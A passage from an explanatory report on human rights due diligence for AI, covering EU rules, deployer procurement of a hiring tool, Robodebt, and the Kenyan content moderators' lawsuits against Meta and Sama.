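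CDT's *Joint Letter CSO CoP* (2025), from a coalition of civil society groups, pointed out that the draft required external assessment only of risks the developer had identified. A developer that found no risk to rights would therefore not have needed an external assessment of such risks.

In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, called the final text a significant step for fundamental rights. Several members of the European Parliament, however, accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk assessment, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*.

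The act does provide a safeguard after harm has occurred by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. According to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), the Commission can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for those already on the market. Refusing to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, does not exempt a developer from the act.

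### Unpublished advice

BSR has carried out more than 120 human rights assessments for the technology sector, including several of generative AI products. It says that few AI assessments had been published in full before its own, and cites Microsoft's assessment of its enterprise cloud and AI services as one exception. Without the full assessments, outsiders can't tell whether a developer missed a harm or knew about it and released the model anyway.

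The assessments are also only advice, and a product manager facing a launch deadline can ignore them. BSR's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so it depends on the industry it assesses. That is a good reason to let others read its findings, though it doesn't prove they are lenient. Raman and colleagues warn that companies could use a framework like theirs for publicity without changing anything important.

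Companies have reasons to keep assessments confidential. Publishing a full assessment might show attackers where the safeguards fail, reveal an unreleased product or expose a dissident who spoke to the assessors. Lawyers also worry that a frank list of known risks will become evidence in a lawsuit, and this worry could make assessors less candid. BSR itself says that disclosures should not help people who want to misuse a model. Companies can also fairly say that the managers responsible for a product should make the final decision on an assessor's advice, since outside assessors do not have to run the product.

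These are good reasons to remove some details or publish six months late, but not to publish nothing. Meta released BSR's full assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar in 2018. In 2022, it published only a short summary of its assessment of India, although campaigners had asked for the whole report. Tessaro could keep its managers in charge and still make the advice harder to ignore by requiring a named executive to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons, before the model goes on sale.

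## Organisations that use AI

Larkfield's customers decide who its products are used on. Elmsund, an invented public hospital in the EU, wants to buy Larkfield's CV-sorting tool. Elmsund receives 12,000 applications a year for nursing and care jobs. The tool would reject some of these and pass the rest to recruiters. Larkfield has tested it, but not on Elmsund's applicants.

### The deployer's procedure

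The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), together with the OECD's advice, suggests eight steps for a deployer:

1. List every AI system in use and the people it affects. Include AI features inside older software and chatbots that staff have signed up for themselves.
2. Set aside the low-risk uses, and record why.
3. Question the supplier about the rest.
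4. Test the system on the organisation's own cases before it affects anyone.
5. Consult the people it will affect, or their representatives.
6. Give a named person the authority, time and information to overrule it.
7. Tell people that the organisation uses it, and how to reach a human.
8. Monitor the results, and stop using the system if the harm passes a limit set in advance.

The first step is difficult. The Working Group concluded that states and businesses have little awareness of their own AI use. In the second step, Elmsund should screen each use rather than each product, because the same software for writing up meetings is low-risk in the finance office but not on a psychiatric ward.

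The OECD also tells organisations that use AI to rank the risks of AI alongside their other risks. If Elmsund's surgical gloves may have been made with forced labour, that risk should take priority over the risks from most of its software. The CV tool still deserves close attention because it determines who gets a chance of work.

Consultation can start before the test and continue after the purchase. Nurses who trained abroad could tell Elmsund that their CVs describe qualifications in unfamiliar terms, and Elmsund could then check how the tool handles those CVs. As an example of consultation after purchase, the Working Group cites a 2021 agreement between unions and the delivery company Just Eat in Spain, which created a commission to supervise changes to the company's algorithms.

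### Questions for the supplier

| Question | A useful answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose decisions did the system learn from? | Employers, countries and dates | "Proprietary data" |
| How often is it wrong, and for whom? | Error rates by group, with the number of people tested | One overall accuracy figure |
| Whose model and data does it use? | Names of the developer and data vendors | "Leading providers" |
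| Who labelled the data, where, and for what pay? | Vendors and subcontractors, countries, lowest effective hourly pay | "Our vendors follow local law" |
| Did the labellers see disturbing material, and may they discuss their conditions? | Exposure limits, counselling, the wording of the secrecy clause | A copy of the vendor's code of conduct |
| What harm have customers reported? | Incidents, and what changed afterwards | "None", without a way to report any |
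| Will you warn us before you change it? | A notice period and a right to test the new version | "Updates are automatic" |

The Working Group tells businesses to examine labelling methods and labellers' working conditions, and says that buyers of AI have largely overlooked the exploitation of workers further up the supply chain. The UN Global Compact also advises companies that buy technology to address risks in its development and to write human rights expectations into supplier contracts.

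If Larkfield will not answer a question, Elmsund's response should depend on the subject. Elmsund can measure the tool's errors itself, so if Larkfield won't discuss them, Elmsund should run a longer test, or not buy the tool if Larkfield won't allow one. But Elmsund cannot find out who labelled the data without Larkfield's help, and Larkfield may have to ask Tessaro, whose model it uses.

Larkfield might object that the answers are trade secrets. Elmsund could offer to sign a confidentiality agreement or let an independent assessor see the documents. The Working Group says that transparency about algorithms should take precedence over trade secrecy claims, especially where the risk is high. If Larkfield still refuses, Elmsund can ask other customers what they know and press Larkfield together with them. Elmsund should do this before it signs or, if it has already bought the tool, make answers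 a condition of renewal.

If Elmsund can neither obtain nor measure the error rates of a tool that can deprive people of a job, it should reject the tool. The decision is harder when a supplier provides no information about data workers. Most suppliers might be unable to provide it today, and a hospital that rejected them all would have no influence over any of them. A reasonable minimum is a contractual commitment to obtain this information by a set date.

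### How a small gap becomes a number of people

In this example, with illustrative numbers, 4,000 of Elmsund's 12,000 applicants are qualified, and 1,000 of those write in a second language. Elmsund runs the tool on past applications, and recruiters who cannot see its decisions read the same CVs.

| Qualified applicants | Number | Wrongly rejected by the tool | Wrongly rejected by recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
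| First-language writers | 3,000 | 6% = 180 people | 8% = 240 people |
| Second-language writers | 1,000 | 10% = 100 people | 8% = 80 people |
| All | 4,000 | 7% = 280 people | 8% = 320 people |

If the tool made as few mistakes with second-language writers as with everyone else, it would wrongly reject 60 of them instead of 100. Because of the four-point gap, 40 qualified people a year lose their chance at Elmsund. If 150 similar employers used the tool, 6,000 people a year would lose out.

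Larkfield's tool wrongly rejects 40 fewer people than the recruiters do, but it also rejects 20 more second-language writers, and the benefit to others does not offset that. If every hospital in the region uses the same tool, it may also reject the same nurse everywhere, whereas two recruiters might disagree about an unusual CV.

A small test could miss the gap. With 200 qualified people in each group, these rates would produce about 12 and 20 wrong rejections, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Elmsund should therefore use as many past applications as it can. It may also need sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities, to check for other gaps. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, deployers of high-risk systems may now process such data to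 detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

New York City requires independent bias audits of hiring tools, and the Working Group considers this requirement a model for AI in general. An outside auditor is less likely to excuse a poor result. But New York's audits compare outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity, so they could miss differences between speakers of different languages.

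### Someone who can overrule the tool

Elmsund could keep the tool and have recruiters check its rejections. If it rejected 7,000 of the 8,000 unqualified applicants as well as the 280 qualified ones, recruiters would have 7,280 rejections to check. At two minutes each, this would take about 243 hours, or six weeks of one person's work. If they caught three out of four wrong rejections, 70 would remain instead of 280.

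That depends on whether the checkers properly review the tool's rejections. People who see the word "reject" next to a name tend to agree with it, particularly when they are busy. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. Elmsund can measure this. About 4% of the tool's rejections are wrong, so a checker who overturns almost no rejections is probably approving them without reading the CVs. Elmsund could test this directly by mixing in some CVs that experienced recruiters have already judged to be good.

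The Working Group recommends that businesses ask for people's consent before using AI. Consent means little in hiring, because applicants who need a job are unlikely to refuse. Employers would help applicants more by telling them about the AI tool before they apply and letting them ask for a human reader without giving a reason. A Philippine bill cited by the Working Group would give people a similar choice where a human alternative is suitable.

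Elmsund should also decide in advance when it would stop using the tool. It might suspend the tool if the gap between the groups exceeds two percentage points in any six-month period. The contract should let Elmsund do this without a penalty, and Elmsund needs enough recruiters to take over the tool's work.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, access to public benefits, policing and migration.

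| Deployer and use | Must it assess? |
|---|---|
| Public hospital, CV sorting | Yes, as a public body |
| Private company that provides a public service, CV sorting | Yes |
| Supermarket chain, CV sorting | No |
| Bank, credit scoring of individuals | Yes |
| Insurer, risk and pricing for life or health cover | Yes |
| City, safety of its water supply | No, since the article leaves out critical infrastructure |

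The supermarket could therefore use the same tool as Elmsund, with the same errors, without having to carry out such an assessment. The European Parliament had wanted to require one from nearly all deployers of high-risk systems, but the final text covers fewer of them.

The assessment has six parts:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people the system is likely to affect
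- the specific harm it could do them
- how humans will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI products and updates the assessment when something changes. The deployer may rely on earlier assessments of similar cases, including the supplier's. Data protection law already requires an assessment of high-risk uses of personal data, and the new assessment should add to that one.

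Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to that year's amendments, gives the new date for the Annex III rules as 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which include Article 27. The main reason the European Union's lawmakers gave for the delay was that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. This is a better reason for delaying suppliers' product rules than for delaying Article 27, since a hospital does not need a technical standard to work out whom it might harm. As of December 2026, no deployer is required to carry out an Article 27 assessment.

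Even when it applies, the article will have gaps. It does not oblige deployers to consult anyone, and it does not cover the labellers, because it concerns people affected by the system's use. The Working Group adds that the act sets no clear red lines, so a deployer could identify a serious risk to rights, record it and go ahead.

It is also uncertain whether Article 27 would cover the city's benefits chatbot. The act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate whether people are eligible for public benefits. The city could argue that the chatbot only gives information. But the woman who asked about her part-time job received what amounted to a decision on her eligibility, and acted on it.

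### The Council of Europe's method

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states, is separate from the EU. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024 to support the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it.

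The method has four parts. An organisation first studies the system's purpose, design and setting, and considers whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. It then engages the people the system may affect, assesses the risks, and plans how to reduce them and provide remedies. The first part could save Elmsund trouble, because a tool for rejecting applicants will not help if its real problem is that too few nurses apply.

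| | Article 27 | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Voluntary |
| Who uses it | Some deployers | Any developer or deployer |
| Measuring harm | No set method | Scale, scope, reversibility and probability |
| Affected people | No duty to consult them | A separate stage for engaging them |
| Review | When something changes | Repeated throughout the system's life |

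HUDERIA is closer to human rights due diligence. Its main disadvantage is that it takes a lot of work, which could be too much for a small clinic with one appointment-booking tool. Elmsund could use HUDERIA for the study and then copy the results into the six parts of Article 27, since a regulator will eventually want those.

### Governments as buyers and users

The Working Group considers some harms from public-sector AI particularly severe, partly because people treated badly by a welfare office cannot go to another one. In Nigeria, a register for COVID-19 cash payments used automated criteria such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account. These may have excluded the people who most needed the money, a problem that poor households could have pointed out if consulted.

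The Working Group says officials who buy AI are at a disadvantage. A few large companies make most of the systems, officials often lack the expertise to question a seller's claims, and a government can become dependent on one supplier. Its report gives examples of better practice. Chile uses standard tender documents to ask suppliers for measures of statistical fairness, extra data protection and an analysis of bias. The EU has drafted model contract clauses for public buyers, and the Netherlands set up a public register of government algorithms in 2022, after a controversy over a system for detecting benefit fraud. Standard clauses help small cities most, because they have too few purchasing staff to write their own.

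The report concentrates on systems built for one task, although many organisations now use general-purpose models for a wide range of tasks. It also gives no evidence that several of its examples of good corporate practice, such as a checklist at the clothing company H&M, prevented harm.

On 18 June 2026, OHCHR published a report for the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* lists the report's recommendations, including independent human rights assessments in public procurement and a right to contest decisions made with AI. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* also lists public registers, independent audits and access to human review.

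The main difference from the 2025 report is that OHCHR treats due diligence as something international law already requires of states, as García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*. The standard grew out of disputes over issues like cross-border pollution. It applies once a state knows or ought to know of a risk, so a government can't claim it didn't know about biased or faulty AI decisions, which researchers have documented for years. If a government cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks of an AI system for welfare or policing, it may have to do without it.

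This is a demanding reading of the law, and governments may well contest it. OHCHR's reports do not bind states, and García Salamanca points out that this one contains no mechanism to enforce its recommendations against an unwilling government.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

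Australia's Robodebt scheme could send a debt notice to someone who owed nothing. If a woman earned A$20,800 in six months of work and then claimed unemployment benefit for six months with no income, the scheme would assume she had earned A$800 in every fortnight of the year, including those on benefit. She would then have to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

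Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but the Working Group lists the lawsuit among court cases about AI and automated decisions, and the same procedure applies. The fourth step, testing on real cases, would have caught the error. If officials had compared the averages with payslips in 500 past cases, they would quickly have seen that the method failed for anyone with irregular income, which is common among benefit claimants.

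Finding the error might not have been enough. The social services department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averages was not consistent with the law, and the government went ahead anyway. Someone also needed the authority to stop the scheme.

### Exceptions for security

The AI Act does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention has similar exemptions. Police and migration authorities must follow the act's rules on high-risk systems, including Article 27, but they do not have to publish their use of these systems in the EU's public database. The Working Group objects that governments are using AI for defence and intelligence with little or no transparency. It also notes that companies may still export systems that are banned in the EU. Its experts said "the exceptions are broad",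 according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*.

OHCHR's 2026 report covers national security and military uses of AI. According to CADE, OHCHR lists law enforcement, border management and the military among the areas that may need stronger limits. These are largely the areas where the law requires the least disclosure.

Governments have a case for some secrecy. If police published exactly how a system flags suspicious payments, criminals would change how they move money. This justifies keeping the method from the public, but regulators should still know the system exists. The act partly addresses this for police and migration systems, which authorities must register in a non-public section of the database that regulators can see. A state could provide similar oversight of its armed forces and intelligence agencies by giving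 an independent inspector security clearance and the power to halt a system.

For some uses, the Working Group and OHCHR both call for more than inspection. The Working Group wants governments to prohibit mass surveillance, predictive policing, social scoring and real-time remote facial recognition. Suppliers remain responsible even where the law exempts the buyer. If a border agency asked Larkfield to adapt its CV tool to score asylum seekers, Larkfield should find out who would check the scores, and refuse if nobody would.

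## Complaints, lawsuits and remedy

Even careful due diligence will miss some harm, and the people who suffer it then need a remedy. The commentary to Principle 25 of the UN Guiding Principles lists several kinds:

- Restitution gives back what people lost, such as unpaid wages, a job or a wrongly stopped benefit.
- Rehabilitation helps them recover, for instance through treatment for trauma.
- Compensation pays for losses that nobody can reverse, such as a year of illness.
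- An apology acknowledges the wrong.
- A guarantee of non-repetition commits the company to change whatever led to the harm.

After Robodebt, Australia's government refunded about A$750 million that it had wrongly collected, and it cancelled a similar amount of debt. It also paid A$112 million in compensation, or about A$260 for each of the 433,000 people affected. In 2025, after a royal commission had shown how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Most people got their refunds years before they received much compensation for the stress.

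Under the Guiding Principles, a company owes a remedy for harm it caused or contributed to, but not for harm it is only directly linked to. A social media company whose targets make its vendor's moderators ill can therefore owe them a remedy even if a court finds that it never employed them.

### Testing a grievance mechanism

A grievance mechanism is a channel through which affected people can complain to or about a company and seek a remedy. Principle 31 of the Guiding Principles sets eight criteria that a grievance mechanism should meet. The table applies them to the cases of a labeller who has signed a secrecy agreement and a person whose loan application was rejected by a bank's AI system.

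| Test | Labeller | Loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Her supervisor has no part in handling complaints | The reviewer did not buy or build the system |
| Accessible | She can use it from her own phone, in her language, after her contract ends | The rejection letter mentions the AI system and gives a contact |
| Predictable | She knows the steps and deadlines | She gets an answer before the house she wants is sold |
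| Equitable | A union or lawyer may read her contract and help her | She learns the main reasons and can correct the data |
| Transparent | She hears about progress, and the company publishes totals without names | The bank publishes how many rejections it reversed |
| Compatible with rights | She can accept treatment without giving up her right to sue | She can still go to a regulator or a court |
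| Source of learning | Complaints on one project change exposure limits on others | Repeated errors lead to a new test of the system |
| Built on dialogue | Workers help to design it | Borrowers' groups help to design it |

The labeller's complaints channel will probably not be accessible to her, because she may think that complaining breaches her agreement with the vendor, even years after the job has ended. A buyer can fix this by requiring the vendor to promise in writing that it will never use the agreement against anyone who complains or seeks medical or legal advice. The buyer should also receive complaints directly, since they may be about the vendor. If a vendor with 400 moderators reports no complaints in a year, the buyer should suspect that the channel isn't working.

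The loan applicant, by contrast, may not know that an AI system was involved, and she cannot see how it treated similar people. In the EU, data protection law lets people contest important decisions that a system makes alone and ask for a human to review them. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Elsewhere, she may depend on the bank's own procedure. In either case, she has no remedy if the reviewer can explain the score but not change the outcome.

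Under Principle 29 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should not use their own complaint channels to undermine unions or block access to courts. A company that judges complaints against itself has a conflict of interest, so complaints about serious injuries need an independent decision-maker.

### The moderators' claims in Kenya

The most important court cases about data work are in Kenya. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi, lost his job in 2019 after trying to organise his colleagues. Time publicised his story in an investigation in February 2022, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit* lists along with Sama's rebuttal. That May, he sued Sama and Meta, alleging forced labour and union-busting. In February 2023, the court refused to strike out the claim against Meta.

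By then, Sama had announced that it would stop moderating content. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers* reports that more than 200 moderators lost their jobs and that 43 of them sued. The group later grew to 185. Meta gave the work to another outsourcing firm, Majorel, which the moderators also sued. They allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*.

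Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no power over a foreign company, and that it had never employed the moderators. In April 2023, a judge rejected the jurisdiction argument. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* says the court relied on the work having taken place in Kenya, through a subcontractor there. In June 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya provisionally treated Meta as the moderators' principal employer and ordered it to provide medical and psychological care while the case continued.

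The court also ordered the companies to keep paying salaries and halt the redundancies, but the same speaker said that Sama and Meta disobeyed. Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that the two sides then tried to settle, but the talks collapsed in October 2023. On 20 September 2024, Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction. According to Musambi (2024) in *Kenya*, the ruling allowed the moderators to sue over the mass dismissal.

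These rulings establish that Kenyan courts can hear the claims, but not that Meta has done anything wrong. Meta's argument that it was not the employer remains its strongest defence at trial, since the June 2023 finding was provisional.

### The medical evidence

In December 2024, the Guardian reported that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had assessed 144 of the 185 claimants and diagnosed all 144 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). According to his assessments, which were filed with the court, symptoms were severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases, mostly at least a year after the claimants had left the job.

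A psychiatrist examined each claimant, which is much stronger evidence of illness than a questionnaire. The examinations are weaker evidence of how common the illness is, because the claimants volunteered and had joined a lawsuit. They also do not show by themselves what caused the illness. Some African moderators come from countries at war, and losing a job can worsen anyone's health. But a court does not have to find that moderation was the only cause. The moderators could strengthen their case with records of what each person watched and for how long, though the companies are more likely than the workers to hold these records.

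Facebook settled a similar claim in the United States in 2020 for $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Each of the roughly 11,250 moderators covered was to receive at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis. Facebook paid even though nearly all the moderators worked for contractors, but the settlement creates no precedent for a Kenyan judge.

### The move to Ghana and the position in late 2026

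Meta's moderation work later left Nairobi as well. In April 2025, the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that about 150 people were moderating Meta's content for Majorel in Accra, Ghana, and that some had depression, anxiety and insomnia. Teleperformance, which owns Majorel, replied that it employed licensed psychologists to support them. *Wellbeing in Crisis*, a student report by Heyworth, also names Accra and Nairobi as key locations for this work.

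The move left the Kenyan claimants with fewer moderation jobs in Nairobi to return to, even if they won. The Kenyan rulings are useful to the workers in Accra but do not bind a Ghanaian court, so the workers would have to fight over jurisdiction again.

Sama kept other work for Meta until 2026. That April, it announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to stay.

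Also in 2026, 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion shillings, Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is 120 million shillings each, or about $930,000, which is far more than most American moderators received, though it is only what the claimants are asking for.

In November 2026, nobody had settled whether Meta owes the moderators anything. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reported that more than 100 former workers were seeking accountability. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reported that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter rules on outsourcing.

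A related case tests how far Kenyan jurisdiction extends. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. One of the Ethiopians is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in 2021 after Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan. Meta argued that its terms of service require such disputes to be heard in American courts.

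Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court kept the case because Sama was reviewing Facebook content in Nairobi when the petitioners filed in December 2022. Sama stopped three months later. On this reasoning, a company could make future claims about harm abroad harder to bring in Kenya by moving its moderators elsewhere. It would have more trouble avoiding claims by the moderators, because their injuries happened in Kenya. The court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026.

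### Did Kenya change the law to protect clients?

GIZ appears to be mistaken in describing the Kenyan amendment on outsourcing as law. Parliament considered two bills called the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024, and only one became an act that year.

| | National Assembly Bill 49 | Senate Bill 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Banking, credit, standards and other business laws | Investment, land, counterfeits and outsourced work |
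| Progress | President signed it on 11 December 2024 | Senate passed it on 7 August 2025 |
| Position in 2026 | In force since 27 December 2024 | Before the National Assembly in June |

Kenya Law's *Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024) gives the dates of the enacted law. EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025) does not list the Employment Act among the main laws the Act changed. In June 2026, the majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, asked the National Assembly to give the Senate's bill its second reading. Mzalendo's *Hansard Summary* shows that he treated the bill as separate from the enacted law.

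The Senate's bill had probably not become law by late 2026. In November, its page on the bill tracker run by Mzalendo, a group that monitors Kenya's parliament, showed no presidential assent. The tracker may be incomplete, though, because it had not recorded the June debate either.

President William Ruto added to the confusion. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025) reports that he told an audience in December 2024 that "we have changed the law", so nobody would take outsourcing companies to court again. The article also describes the Senate's vote as passing the bill "into law".

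Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, says the bill gives technology companies immunity, while TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents it as a way to make outsourcing firms responsible for their workers. The text in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* fits TechCabal's description better. Under clause 11, an outsourcing firm must "be responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about the employment contract, and cannot defend itself by arguing that someone else benefited from the work. The clause does not mention or exempt clients.

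Mutemi's concern is still reasonable. If the law names the outsourcing firm as the responsible employer, Meta could argue that no other company can be an employer. That would weaken the theory behind the June 2023 order, though the text would not stop a moderator from suing a client for negligence or a breach of constitutional rights. A better clause would state that the firm's responsibility does not reduce the client's. Clause 10 could help some workers by counting people who do outsourced work remotely as employees.

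The bill's sponsor, Aaron Cheruiyot, said it collected changes that industry had requested to attract investment, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Senator clarifies his proposed bill seeking bar tech companies being sued*. Radio Generation's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law* reports that tech workers asked the High Court to stop the bill and that the Senate called their petition speculative. In 2026, gig workers were still asking for changes to three clauses, according to Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*.

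### National Contact Points

Every government that follows the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises must run a National Contact Point, an office that handles complaints about companies. Anyone with a legitimate interest can complain, without a lawyer and at no charge. The office decides whether the complaint merits attention, offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end. It cannot order a company to pay or to attend mediation. Kenya does not have such an office, so a content moderator in Nairobi would normally complain to the one in the company's home country.

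The complaint closest to data work concerned Teleperformance. In April 2020, the union federation UNI Global and French unions complained to the French office about health risks and restrictions on organising in several countries during the pandemic. The office closed the case in 2021 and recommended stronger due diligence and better engagement with workers' representatives. In December 2022, Teleperformance and UNI signed a global agreement on the right to organise. The complaint probably helped bring about the agreement, but UNI had been campaigning for years and had other means of pressure.

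Complaints about technology have had weaker results. In 2013, Privacy International and other groups complained to the UK office about Gamma, a company they accused of selling spyware to Bahrain. The office could not confirm the sale, but in 2015 it criticised Gamma's lack of human rights due diligence. A year later, it reported that Gamma had made no progress. OECD Watch's 2015 review of 250 complaints found that only 1% had directly improved conditions for the people affected, and only 14% had produced any benefit.

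### Courts and regulators in France, Germany and England

Under France's duty of vigilance law, unions and campaign groups can give a company formal notice that its due diligence plan is inadequate. If the company does not comply within three months, they can ask a Paris court to order changes. UNI and the legal group Sherpa sent Teleperformance such a notice in 2019. In December 2023, in the first ruling on the merits under the law, the court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its risk map and consult unions about its complaints channel. The court refused to make La Poste publish its list of subcontractors, so a French court order might not help a labeller find out which company's model she trained.

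The French law also allows injured people to claim compensation, but they have to prove a fault, an injury and a causal link between the two.

Germany's act works mainly through a regulator, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). BAFA must investigate if a worker abroad credibly claims that a covered company's failure to comply has violated her rights or may soon do so. Unions and campaign groups can help her file. In 2023, campaigners and a Bangladeshi union complained about Amazon and IKEA over factory safety. A complaint about a data vendor's subcontractor could also give the buyer concrete signs of abuse, which would trigger its duty to examine indirect suppliers. BAFA can order changes and impose fines but cannot award damages. The act creates no new right to compensation, although it lets a German union or campaign group conduct a worker's lawsuit under other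 laws.

English courts have let people harmed abroad sue British companies for negligence, meaning carelessness that causes harm. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to sue a British parent company in England over pollution from its subsidiary's mine. A parent can owe a duty of care if it controls, supervises or advises on the harmful activity. In December 2024, the Court of Appeal let 24 migrant workers from Nepal and Bangladesh bring claims in England against Dyson over alleged forced labour at a Malaysian supplier. Dyson did not own the supplier, so the case is closer than *Vedanta* to outsourced data work. The court ruled on where the claims should be heard and did not decide whether Dyson was liable.

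### What the EU removed from the CSDDD

The 2024 version of the CSDDD would have given injured people across the EU the same basic claim. A company would have been liable if it intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end a harm and someone suffered damage as a result, though not if its business partners alone caused the damage. The 2026 amendment deleted that rule and two others that supported it:

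- Member states no longer have to let unions and campaign groups sue on behalf of injured people.
- Member states no longer have to apply their liability rules when foreign law governs a claim. A Kenyan labeller who sues a French buyer in Paris may therefore find that the court decides her claim under Kenyan law, because she suffered the harm there.

Whether a company is liable for failing to do due diligence depends on national law. If it is liable, the injured person must still receive full compensation. States must also allow at least five years to sue, prevent costs from being prohibitive and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. From 2029, companies will have to run complaints procedures, and people will be able to report concerns to national regulators.

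### Where claims break down

| Obstacle | Why it stops a data worker's claim | What eases it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the client | She doesn't know whose model she trained | Data access requests; information requests in Norway; a German investigation |
| Jurisdiction | The client has no office in her country | The Kenyan rulings; English negligence claims; French courts and contact points in the client's home country |
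| Proof of cause | She must link her illness to the client's conduct | French orders, German complaints and contact points, which do not require proof of injury |
| Cost | A lawsuit can cost more than she could win | Contact points and German complaints, which are free; group claims |
| Delay | She needs treatment and income now | Interim court orders; contact points, which aim to finish in about a year |

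The routes that remove the most obstacles rarely lead to compensation. Contact points ease four of the five obstacles but cannot award anything. A compensation claim can pay for treatment, but the claimant must first overcome all five.

Proof is also difficult further up the supply chain. In March 2024, a US appeals court rejected a claim by Congolese children hurt in cobalt mines, and by the families of children who died there, against Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla. The court held that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies participants in a venture with the mine operators. The moderators have a stronger link to Meta because they worked on its content.

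Group claims reduce the cost to each person but do not remove it. If a case costs $500,000, one moderator who earned $400 a month could never pay for it. Sharing the cost between 185 people would bring it to about $2,700 each, nearly seven months' pay, so they would still need funding from a charity or union, or lawyers who charge only if they win.

Delay is the hardest obstacle to reduce, because a company can appeal at each stage. Meta's appeal on jurisdiction alone took until September 2024, 17 months after the first ruling in the mass dismissal case. Motaung's claim was four and a half years old in November 2026. Interim orders help only if the companies obey them. A company that disputes liability could still fund independent treatment immediately, under a written agreement that neither side will use the payment as evidence in court.

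## Judging whether due diligence was done

Most people harmed along the AI supply chain will never get a court to examine a company's files, so investors, journalists, regulators and customers have to judge due diligence mainly from what companies publish. A company can publish a long report without having changed anything for miners or data labellers.

### Activity and results

Suppose Larkfield reports that both its data vendors signed its supplier code, that it carried out four audits and that every labeller took a course on resilience. These figures measure activity, and all of them could be true in a year when the labellers' pay fell. A measure of results would show what happened to people, for instance that the labellers' effective pay rose from $1.78 to $2.46 an hour.

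| Layer | Activity that companies count | Result for people | Who outside the company might know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Smelters that passed an audit | Miners' earnings and deaths | Local researchers, miners' groups |
| Chips and servers | Factory audits | Recruitment fees repaid per worker; injuries | Migrant workers' groups, labour inspectors |
| Data centres | Public meetings | Homes with weak water pressure on the hottest days | The water utility, neighbours |
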